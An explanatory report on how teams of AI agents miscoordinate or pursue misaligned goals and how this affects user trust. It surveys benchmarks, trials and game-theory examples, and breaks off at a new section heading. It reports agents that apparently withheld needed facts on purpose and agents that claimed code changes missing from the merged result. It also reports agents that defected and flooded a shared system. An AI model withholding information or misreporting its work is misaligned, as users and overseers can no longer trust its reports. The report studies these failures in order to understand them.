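# Miscoordination and Goal Misalignment in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems, and Their Effect on User Trust

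## What autonomous multi-agent systems are and who they act for

An autonomous multi-agent system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that work over many steps with little human direction and whose actions affect one another's results. These systems already search for information, write software and look for security flaws in it. They can fail in ways that a single program cannot. Agents with the same goal can still interfere with one another, which is miscoordination. Agents can also pursue goals that differ from one another's, or from what the person who set the task wanted, which is goal misalignment. Either failure matters for trust, because that person usually sees the result but little of the work behind it, and still has to decide how much to rely on it.

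Only a minority of users run several agents at once, but the practice is spreading. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that 84% of users of Claude Code, a rival tool, run only one or two agents at a time. Neither figure is an exact count of people using teams of agents, because agents that one person runs side by side may be doing unrelated jobs, and a count of sessions can miss helpers that an agent starts by itself.

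### From language model to agent

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. Today its core is usually a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text in reply to text. A language model alone can describe how to book a hotel but cannot book one. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding instructions, tools, some form of memory and a loop. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 engineering post from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

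In this loop, an ordinary program sends the model its instructions, the goal and a list of tools it may call, such as a web search or a booking service. The model replies with text that either requests a tool or reports that the work is finished. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, so the sequence is not fixed beforehand.

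Agents have memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In Anthropic's research system, the window held 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the system cut off anything beyond that. The lead agent therefore saved its plan to a separate store at the start, so that it would still have the plan if a long job exceeded the window.

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can take actions such as editing files, running commands and spending money. Its bad actions have already happened by the time anyone reads about them, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. It is not always clear when an AI system counts as an agent, and autonomy comes in degrees.

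### Why divide the work

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons for putting several agents on one task. Parts of the task may have to happen separately and at the same time, the whole task might be too complex for a single agent, and if one agent fails, others may still succeed.

Another reason to use several agents is that a language model's context window is limited. Each helper agent can read widely in its own window and pass back only a summary, so the group can get through far more text than one agent could. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a team outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

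That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of teamwork, because much of the advantage may come from using more computation rather than from dividing the job well. Teams used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the amount of text processed alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also warned that the teams of that time were poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies between their parts. A research question is easy to split because two agents can read about two companies independently, but a trip is harder because the flight, hotel and meetings all constrain one another.

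### Three ways to arrange a group

In the most common design, a lead agent splits the task and assigns the parts to helper agents. In Anthropic's research system, the lead reads the user's question, makes a plan and starts several helpers, which search in parallel and report back. The lead then decides whether it needs another round. In the 2025 version, the lead waited for each batch of helpers to finish and could not redirect them midway, and the helpers could not coordinate with each other. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team, in which one lead and 999 helpers together wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

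Other groups consist of peers that share a workspace without anyone assigning the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a trial in which 45 agents were told to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post to a common forum. They reviewed one another's findings, built tools for themselves and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. An agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work, which made the task easier to share. Anthropic found that agents generally work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool that takes a defined request and returns a defined answer, but have difficulty when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals.

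Some groups of agents form without anyone setting them up. Agents belonging to different people meet in one environment, such as a market, a road or a booking service, and affect one another whether or not their makers ever tested them together. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an automated assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This suits the user but leaves no tables for other assistants to book, and their natural response is to reserve early and everywhere too.

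### Principals, handoffs and shared state

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A user is a principal who gives the system a task. A lead agent and its helpers normally share one principal, as do the 45 flaw-hunting agents. The restaurant assistants have as many principals as there are diners.

In a team with a lead, the helpers act for a user they never hear from directly, because the request reaches them only in the lead's paraphrase. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work or information to another. Anthropic's engineers concluded that each helper needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its part of the task. If the user said "somewhere quiet, I have an early start" and the lead passes on only the dates and the city, the helper books a room without knowing that the user needs quiet. Information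 is also lost on the way back, when helpers condense their findings.

Agents can influence one another without a handoff through shared state, which is any record of the work that several agents read and change, such as files, bookings or task lists. In the Fermat project, the agents used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Unlike a handoff, an entry in a shared record has no particular recipient, and it can change after an agent has read it. Unless the system has a way to notify the agents that relied on the old entry, they will keep relying on it.

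### A trip that fails while every agent does its job

*Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux and colleagues, 2025), a paper on interface design, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case. A user asks for a five-day travel itinerary. A lead agent divides the request among a booking agent that manages reservations, a budget agent that may adjust costs, and a calendar agent that schedules meetings. The booking agent reserves a hotel, but the budget agent immediately cancels it and books a cheaper one. The calendar agent arranges the user's commitments around the first hotel.

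The damage is easier to see if the first hotel is next to a client's office, the cheaper one is an hour away, and the calendar agent reads the booking just before the budget agent changes it.

| Step | What happens | The agent's own job | Hotel on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Booking agent reserves a room | Find a room for the dates: done | First hotel |
| 2 | Calendar agent reads the booking | Learn where the user will stay: done | First hotel |
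| 3 | Budget agent cancels and rebooks | Lower the cost: done | Cheaper hotel |
| 4 | Calendar agent sets a meeting for 8 a.m. at the client's office | Fit meetings to the hotel it read: done | Cheaper hotel |

Each of the three agents would pass if checked separately, because the room exists, the price went down, and the meeting is a short walk from the hotel the calendar agent had on file. But the user wakes up at a different hotel, an hour's travel from an appointment that is about to start.

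The calendar agent scheduled meetings around a reservation that no longer stood. Whether it did its job depends on how its instructions were worded. It did if it was told only to fit the meetings to the reservation, but not if it was told to confirm first that the reservation still stood. The stricter instruction makes the error less likely but doesn't prevent it, because the budget agent can still rebook a second after the check. Dependable fixes involve more than one agent, such as a rule that no agent schedules until the hotel is final, or a message from the budget agent to every agent that used the old booking. The fault lies in the missing link between steps 3 and 4 rather than in any single agent's job description.

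Scibelli and colleagues conclude from the case that the user loses trust even though the agents are capable, because the user cannot verify what the agents did, undo the chain of mistakes or understand how they made their decisions. This is plausible, but they did not test such a system with users, and they list studies of trust among their future work.

### Sorting failures by what the agents are after

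Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but fall short of the best joint result. Agents have the same objective if they win or lose together, as teammates do, but not if each wants a prize that only one can have. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to cooperate. They use the term for any result that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another, so it includes overfishing a lake as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when sellers' agents fix prices.

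Goal misalignment is broader than conflict in this sense. It includes both the differences between agents' goals that give rise to conflict and the gap between what the user wanted and what the system pursues. Hammond and colleagues set that gap aside on the grounds that it arises in much the same way with a single AI system. But it can let down a user who hands a task to a team of agents just as conflict among the agents can.

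A payoff table makes these distinctions exact. It lists one agent's options down the side and another's along the top, and each cell holds two numbers that rate that combination by each agent's own goal. Here the first number is the budget agent's and the second is the calendar agent's. The values are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | Calendar agent plans around the first hotel | Calendar agent plans around the cheaper hotel |
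|---|---|---|
| **Budget agent keeps the first hotel** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Budget agent rebooks** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The two numbers match in every cell, so the agents have a common interest, and ending up in the bottom left cell is pure miscoordination. If the budget agent instead cares only about money saved, rebooking is worth 3 to it whatever happens to the meetings, and the bottom left cell becomes 3, 0. The same ruined trip is now a conflict. Planning around the cheaper hotel would have helped the calendar agent without lowering the budget agent's payoff. The table does not include the user's payoff. If the user cared most about staying near the client, the agents could coordinate perfectly on 3, 3 and still deliver the wrong trip.

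Distinguishing miscoordination from conflict and collusion matters because the remedies differ. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of agents, treats miscoordination as a technical failure that common standards and better error handling can reduce. It attributes conflict and collusion to the agents' incentives, which safety training may not overcome. Hammond and colleagues likewise expect miscoordination to decrease as agents become more capable, but warn that conflict may get worse. Both views treat agents as competently pursuing a definite objective. That description fits agents built on language models only loosely, since their objective is often a few sentences in a handoff, which two readers could interpret differently.

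## Miscoordination: agents that share a goal and still fail

A team that wins or loses together is playing a common-interest game, in which each outcome gives all players the same payoff. Let u(a) be the payoff each agent receives when the group takes the combination of actions a, and let u* be the payoff of the best available combination. The group miscoordinates to the extent that u(a) falls short of u*. No player can gain by lying or holding back, and Hammond and colleagues point out that if the agents can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. Yet miscoordination is common among language models, even though they exchange messages easily and even when each agent does its own job well.

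### Matching and differing

Some common-interest games reward agents for making the same choice. For example, two agents that exchange data need to use the same file format, but it hardly matters which one. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case with driving conventions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if every driver follows it, but in simulated traffic scenes the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

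Other games reward agents for choosing differently, as when a team decides who does which job. Suppose ten agents face ten jobs, and the shared payoff is the number of jobs that at least one agent takes. If a lead assigns each agent a different job, the team covers all ten. If each agent picks at random without seeing the other picks, it has a 0.9 probability of missing any given job. All ten agents miss that job with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the expected number of jobs covered is 10 × (1 − 0.35), or about 6.5. If the agents are identical and all conclude that the same job is "most urgent", they all take it and cover only one.

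| How ten agents choose | Jobs covered, out of ten | Chance that all ten settle on the same one of ten file formats |
|---|---|---|
| A lead assigns the choice | 10 | Certain |
| Each agent picks at random | About 6.5 | One in a billion |
| Identical agents reason identically | 1 | Certain |

Identical agents tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when they need to choose differently. Real projects often require some choices to match and others to differ. For example, agents writing one program must use the same data format but work on different parts, so making them more alike helps them agree on the format but makes it harder to divide the work.

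A shared record of claims can help with both. If the ten agents can see which jobs are still unclaimed after their random picks, and the surplus agents pick again at random from those, the expected number of jobs covered rises from 6.5 to about 8.9. This only works if the agents read the record before choosing and the record is up to date.

### How small errors compound

Agents that work in sequence can also fail because each handoff may lose or distort something. If each handoff has a 0.98 probability of preserving everything that matters, work that goes through ten handoffs arrives intact with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so nearly one job in five would go wrong. After fifty handoffs, only 36% of jobs would arrive intact.

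This multiplication assumes that a failure at one handoff doesn't change the chance of failure at another, and that nobody repairs errors along the way. Agents built on the same model probably violate the first assumption, because wording that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the next. In the extreme case, all ten handoffs succeed or fail together, and 98% of jobs arrive intact.

Correlated errors can make backup agents useless. If three agents with independent error rates of 2% vote on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If all three make their mistakes on the same questions, the majority is wrong 2% of the time, the same as a single agent.

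Checking at each handoff greatly reduces the loss. If each receiver catches and repairs half the errors, the loss per handoff falls to 1% and 90% of jobs arrive intact. If it catches and repairs nine in ten, 98% of jobs arrive intact. But a receiver built on the same model as the sender may overlook the errors the sender is prone to make.

Agents working in parallel can also fail more often as the team grows. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a different feature to add to the same program, then combined the results. In a small trial on 46 tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three agents 46.5% and four agents 30.0%. If each agent added the same independent risk of failure, the two-agent result would imply success rates of 57% for three agents and 47% for four. If each pair of agents did, it would imply 32% and 10%. The measured rates fall between these,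 which suggests that the risk grows faster than the number of agents but slower than the number of pairs, though 46 tasks are too few to say much more.

### Outdated views of shared work

When agents read and change the same record, each can correctly understand the version it saw without knowing that the record has since changed. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example. One agent speeds up a price service by adding a cache, a store of recently used prices, and changes the existing update function so that it removes any changed price from the cache. Meanwhile, a second agent, which cannot see the cache, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each agent's code passes its tests, and the two changes combine without any warning. But if a customer looks up an item at 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the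 next customer still sees the cached price of 100.

Xia and colleagues measured this kind of failure with 36 tasks built from real functions in Django, a widely used web framework. A script changed how a function worked while GPT-5.5, which could not see the change, wrote code that relied on that function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. A short message describing the change fixed 82% of the runs.

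In tests on 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had made, only one of 834 runs showed a clash. Neither this result nor the one from the constructed tasks shows how often clashes occur in everyday work, because the constructed tasks forced the conflict and human review had probably removed most conflicts from the historical changes.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which teams of up to five agents worked through twenty small programming jobs. In some runs the experimenters assigned the jobs beforehand, and in others the agents exchanged messages and chose their own. When agents chose their own jobs, conflicts arose that the experimenters had not planted. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started jobs before the code those jobs depended on existed.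 These teams had a median of 19 failed tests per run, compared with 4 for teams with pre-assigned jobs. They were also slower than a single agent, with a median speed of 0.88 times the solo speed, compared with 1.36 times for the pre-assigned teams. Pre-assignment had the small drawback that a team had to wait longer for its slowest member.

Overwriting files can do harm even when the final product works. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a coding run in which a helper agent replaced two files in a shared folder with versions that had a different layout. The finished program passed its official test, but the lead agent was now wrong about what the folder contained and had to do unplanned work to fit the parts together.

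Software can catch some of these errors when an agent tries to write a change. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) presents STORM, a system that records which version of each file an agent has read. If one of those files has since changed, STORM rejects the agent's edit and returns the current version so the agent can try again. A similar check would have caught the calendar agent's mistake in the travel example, but not a rebooking made after the check.

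### Clashing conventions and duplicated work

Communication between agents does not reliably prevent miscoordination. In the main CooperBench experiment, pairs of agents worked on 652 programming tasks. Each agent built one of two features in its own copy of the code, and the agents could message each other at any time. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features.

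The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced the number of textual conflicts, where two agents change the same lines, but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by the difference between agreeing where to edit and agreeing what the code should do. In one case, two agents carefully divided up the line numbers to avoid overlapping edits, but failed to agree on which values their functions should use because they never discussed them.

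Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers under the same constraints solved about nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for agents, so splitting the work was not itself the obstacle.

Agents also duplicated each other's work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes one agent warning its partner that adding a certain section of code to both branches would create a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and did so. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% of them to this sort of failure, in which one agent clearly says what it is doing and the other carries on as if it had not. They attributed another 32% to broken promises, such as an agent reporting a change that was missing from the merged code, and the remaining 26% to poor communication, including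 direct questions that the partner never answered.

Teams with a lead can have the same problems if the lead divides the files without settling how they connect. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes a lead that assigned the code to one helper and the tests to another, but gave neither a full description of the functions both had to use. In other runs, a replacement helper repeated its predecessor's work because nobody had told it what was already done.

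### Information never passed on

An agent may also fail to send a fact that another agent needs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a setting designed to make sharing as easy as possible. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required facts held by other copies. Agents lost nothing by sending a fact, a public directory listed who held what, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple script requested every fact it lacked, sent every fact requested of it and submitted each task as soon as it was finished. It completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, but o3, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, reached only 17%.

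Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the script's total, so its agents could ask for facts and hand in tasks. When the program made the requests and the agents answered them, o3 reached 15% because its agents were failing to send what others needed.

The agents' written reasoning suggested that some of this was deliberate. Deliberate withholding does not fit the definition of miscoordination well, because an agent that withholds facts on purpose is not really pursuing the group's payoff, even if it was instructed to.

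Agents can fail to get information to the right teammate without intending to withhold it. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams whose members each see only part of the situation. One failure it lists is an agent telling a fact to a teammate who doesn't need it instead of the one who does.

A group can settle on the wrong answer even when everyone is free to speak. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the worse option, and the group can see that the other is better only by pooling facts that individual members hold. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two job candidates, investments or properties and then voted. Each model was tested in 400 discussions. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups built on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although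 a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

The weaker groups were right less often than a coin toss would have been because the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and they seldom overcame this in discussion. To succeed, an agent has to recognise that its private fact matters and share it, and the others have to give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus, two steps at which human groups also fail.

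### The Collaboration Tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much performance two agents lose when they have to solve a problem by conversation. They took puzzles that a model could usually solve alone, split the facts so that neither half was enough, and gave one half to each of two copies of the model. The copies exchanged messages until one declared an answer. The tax is the model's average score when it works alone with all the facts, minus the pair's average score. In the notation above, the solo score stands in for u*, the best result available.

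The experiment covered 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models, with 50 runs for each combination. Spatial puzzles included finding a route through a maze when each agent could see only part of it. Relational puzzles included answering questions about a family tree when each agent knew only some of the links. Constraint puzzles included scheduling meetings when each agent knew the availability of only half the participants. On average, pairs scored 28% lower than agents working alone. The loss was 44% on spatial puzzles, 24% on relational ones and 15% on constraint puzzles. It was smaller for more capable models, and on constraint puzzles Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone.

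Part of the loss might come from the difficulty of combining two partial descriptions rather than from the conversation, since the descriptions could use different coordinates or names. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving both to a single agent.

| Average score (maximum 1) | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with the complete puzzle | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent with both partial descriptions | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
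| Two agents with one description each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |

The single agent kept at least 93% of its score, so combining the descriptions accounts for little of the loss. Between 80% and 86% of the gap appeared only when two agents had to share the work, even though one agent could simply have pasted its whole description into a message and left the other to solve the puzzle.

Sun and colleagues trace the failures to four points in a conversation:

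- **Unsupported claims.** On a street map, one agent listed walls at positions where its own map had none, because it had swapped the rows and columns. Its partner never questioned the list, and the pair planned their route around walls that did not exist.
- **Missing questions.** Two agents with six clues each took turns announcing a clue and never asked for the ones they lacked. They got one of twelve answers right.
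- **No combined picture.** A pair in a maze stopped after four messages, having agreed on nothing but the first move.
- **No re-checking.** One agent wrote out a combined map with a wall on a certain square, proposed a route through that square and declared the puzzle finished in the same message. Its partner had no chance to object.

Two or more of these faults appeared in 67% of the failed runs and none in 13%, so the list doesn't cover every failure. A language model labelled the faults, and human experts agreed with its labels fairly well, though agreement was lower on re-checking.

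Sun and colleagues provided stronger evidence by trying to fix the faults. They added four instructions to the agents' prompt: cite the source of each claim, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined facts, and have the partner redo the reasoning before any agent finishes. Together these recovered about 38% of the lost performance. Without the instruction to redo the reasoning, the other three recovered only about 10%. Dropping the instruction to write out the combined facts made almost no difference, even though the lack of a combined picture had been the best single predictor of failure in the original runs. The estimates are uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, but they fit the idea that an error passed between agents does the most harm when no agent checks it again.

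Working with a weaker partner can also lower a capable agent's performance. GPT-5 scored 0.93 alone and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, but together they scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which model started.

The study covers only pairs of agents, only puzzles, and mostly models from 2025 or earlier. But newer models can also do worse as a team than alone. *Sanzaru* compared three agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, with one agent that could see everything the three could see between them. The single agent's advantage ranged from zero to more than 70 percentage points, depending on the type of task.

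### Near-identical agents making the same choice

In an early trial, Anthropic saw something close to the case of ten agents that all pick the same job. Thirty agents built on one model started work on a shared program at the same time. Each had to name its branch, the separate line of work in which a programmer develops a change, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". They couldn't see one another's choices first, so nothing led them to pick different names.

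The pattern extended beyond names. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several, in separate runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked a group to have each member build something impressive, over half the agents wrote either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

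People differ in training, habits and taste, so they spread across the available options without anyone planning it. Copies of a model differ only in the text they have received and the software around them. Anthropic expects agents outside its trials to vary more, because they will have different histories and developers, but still to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. Giving each agent a random number or an assigned role could easily restore some of the missing variety, but someone has to notice beforehand that the task requires agents to act differently.

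### Teams of up to 80 agents building a game

Anthropic's largest test of coordination required agents to match one another in some ways and differ in others. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the main version of the program, and Anthropic tracked the share that the team merged. It also tracked code sharing, which is the proportion of code in the files an agent worked on that came from other agents. A score of zero means that the agent worked only in files that no other agent touched.

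In teams of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the trial, agents worked in the same files. Their pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of pull requests they merged fell steeply as the teams grew. In the 80-agent runs, the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 team opened 980, and both left most of them unresolved. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code.

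All the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people and had baffling interfaces. Agents can therefore achieve a high merge rate, with few conflicts between their changes, without producing a good game.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. One version told the agents only to form teams and work together, another told them which teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that assigning jobs in advance cut failures sharply, but in their experiment the experimenters assigned jobs whose boundaries and order were already known. Making one agent the chief executive still leaves it to work out how to divide a game that nobody has designed yet.

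Coordination is much easier when the parts of a task are independent, as when Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search for security flaws. The team, built on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. A comparison group of agents that worked separately, each on a part of the code that Anthropic had chosen, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

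Most of this advantage came from where the team searched. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core folders to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents, and within those folders the cost per flaw was comparable. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so they complemented each other.

### Do newer models coordinate better or avoid shared work?

Keeping to one's own files is a good strategy when the parts of a task barely interact. Human programmers divide up files to avoid conflicts, and the successful pairs in CooperBench often did so down to the line number. Engineers also design systems to avoid conflicts. According to *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on managing simultaneous edits, existing systems run one agent at a time, divide the files in advance, or give each agent a separate copy and merge the copies at the end. But when the parts do interact, dividing the work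 this way only postpones the problem until someone puts the parts together, as the price cache shows.

Other results suggest real improvement. Mythos 5 did far better than the other models on hidden-profile tasks, which agents cannot solve by avoidance because the answer depends on facts that different agents hold. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of simulated robots, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held up fairly well as teams grew from two agents to four, while weaker models declined more.

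*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 of the most recent models on 240 team tasks and scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. In one group of tests, a teammate had the decisive fact but did not realise its importance, and the model had to keep asking until the teammate shared it. Gemini 4 Argon passed 94% of these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 92%, GPT-6 Astra 91% and Claude Fable 5.1 74%. Open-weight models averaged 30%.

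These tests are easier in one respect than Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks, because the teammate followed a script and revealed the fact once the model asked properly, so the model didn't have to change a group's mind. Even the best models were far from reliable teammates. Across all eight skills that Wu and colleagues measured, every model's score was 20 to 47 points lower when a teammate created a problem than when the teammate behaved well. General capability predicted much of the result, but models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points.

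Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to ease as models improve, and these results mostly support that for the strongest models. The improvement is much less certain when nothing prompts the agents to coordinate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a store they could all read and write but did not tell them to coordinate through it. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in all 40, but Claude Sonnet 5 agents coordinated in only 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in none of 50.

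Sonnet 5 shared code most successfully in the game-building trial, where the prompt told agents to work together. The two Claude models ran with different effort settings, so the comparison between them is rough, but the results do not match the models' general ability. In the main experiment, the difference lay mostly in whether agents wrote anything to the store.

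## Goal misalignment: agents that pursue different ends

Agents that share every relevant fact and never overwrite each other's files can still produce a bad result if their goals are misaligned. The system as a whole may pursue something other than what its user wanted, one part may have a target that works against the rest of the task, or several agents may faithfully serve different principals who want incompatible things. These problems need different solutions. A clearer request helps when a system has misunderstood its user, but not when two users want the last hotel room and each has an agent trying to book it.

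### What the user wanted and what the system pursues

People leave most of what they want unsaid. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which any sensible shopper would take to mean shoes in the right size, at an acceptable price and delivered in time. An agent that takes the words literally can order a pair that doesn't fit and report that the task is done.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. On a trading floor, an agent then tried to swap each person's book for one they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent was still wrong about nearly two pairs in five.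 The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they were trading for.

### A part's target and the whole task

Designers often give each part of a system its own target, because a part can't easily measure its effect on the whole. *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders* (Ranganathan, Dharmaratnakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a short-video platform in which a main agent tries to maximise watch time. Each helper agent maximises one other signal, such as likes, follows or comments, and the main agent decides how much weight to give each helper's information.

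This works as long as the clips that get likes also keep people watching. But if a viewer quickly likes a clip and then leaves to show it to a friend, one helper succeeds and the main agent loses. Ranganathan and colleagues list such conflicts among the main risks of the design, though their survey doesn't measure how often they occur.

Even if the main agent gets the weights exactly right, the viewer may have wanted to watch for twenty minutes and go to bed early. All the parts of the system would then work together towards a goal that isn't the viewer's.

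### How a goal changes as agents restate it

A goal can also change as it passes down a chain of agents, even if every agent summarises it in good faith. Suppose a user asks a lead agent for a cheap hotel that must be within walking distance of the client's office, and mentions an early start the next day. The lead agent asks a budget agent for the cheapest hotel within walking distance of the office. The budget agent then asks a search helper for the cheapest hotel in the city.

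| Hotel | Price | Distance from the client | At night | Best answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $210 | 5 minutes on foot | Quiet | The user's request |
| B | $150 | 15 minutes on foot | Above a nightclub | The lead's version |
| C | $90 | An hour by train | Quiet | The budget agent's version |

The search helper returns hotel C, which correctly answers the request it received. If the budget agent checks hotel C against the wording it sent out, it will approve the result. If it checks against the wording it received, it will catch its own omission but not the lead's, so even a careful budget agent would return hotel B.

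In this example, "cheapest" stays in every summary because it is short and easy to check, while the conditions that limit it get dropped because they look like detail. The goal at the bottom of the chain can therefore be simpler and more extreme than the one at the top. One remedy is to send the user's own words along with every restated task, but this takes up room in each helper's context window, and some users won't want every helper to read the whole request.

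### Two users, two agents and one budget

Now suppose every agent knows exactly what its user wants and pursues only that. Two researchers share an overnight budget for running AI models, and each has an agent. An agent can hold back, running only its user's important jobs, or grab, starting all its user's jobs at once. If both grab, the jobs interfere with each other, and the system spends part of the budget on work that it interrupts and has to redo. In the table, the first number is the result for agent A's user and the second is for agent B's user.

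| | Agent B holds back | Agent B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Agent A grabs** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A's user gets 5 if A grabs and 4 if A holds back. If B grabs, A's user gets 2 if A grabs and 1 if A holds back. Grabbing is better for A's user whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both agents grab, so each user gets 2, although each would have gotten 4 if both agents had held back. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, neither agent has made an error, because holding back alone would have cut its own user's result from 2 to 1.

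Even if both agents promise to hold back, A still expects to do better by grabbing, whether it believes B (5 rather than 4) or not (2 rather than 1). Unlike agents that share a goal, each agent here has a reason to break its promise as soon as it has made it.

A commitment can stop an agent from grabbing when a promise alone cannot. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that one either cannot go back on it or loses something by doing so. If an agent loses c points for breaking its promise, grabbing yields 5 − c or 2 − c, and holding back is better in both cases once c exceeds 1. The owner of the budget could impose such a penalty, or set a quota that makes grabbing impossible. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments can also be used to do harm, since they can make a threat believable.

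Repetition might help too. Suppose the agents share a budget every night, and each holds back until the other grabs, then grabs every night after that. An agent that grabs tonight gains 1 point but loses 2 on each later night. If each night is followed by another with probability p, the expected number of later nights is p/(1 − p). The expected loss from grabbing is then 2p/(1 − p), which is at least as large as the 1-point gain when p is at least one third, so holding back is at least as good as grabbing.

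Agents built on language models do not reliably find this solution. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic found that the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their total reward. By contrast, some decision theorists, as Hammond and colleagues explain, think near-identical agents ought to cooperate in such games, because each can expect the other to choose as it does.

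Much the same happened when Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests, some sent 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Hammond and colleagues describe an earlier test in which language models had to fish a lake, graze a pasture and manage pollution together. Even the most advanced of the 15 models avoided collapse only 54% of the time.

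### If every agent is aligned with its principal

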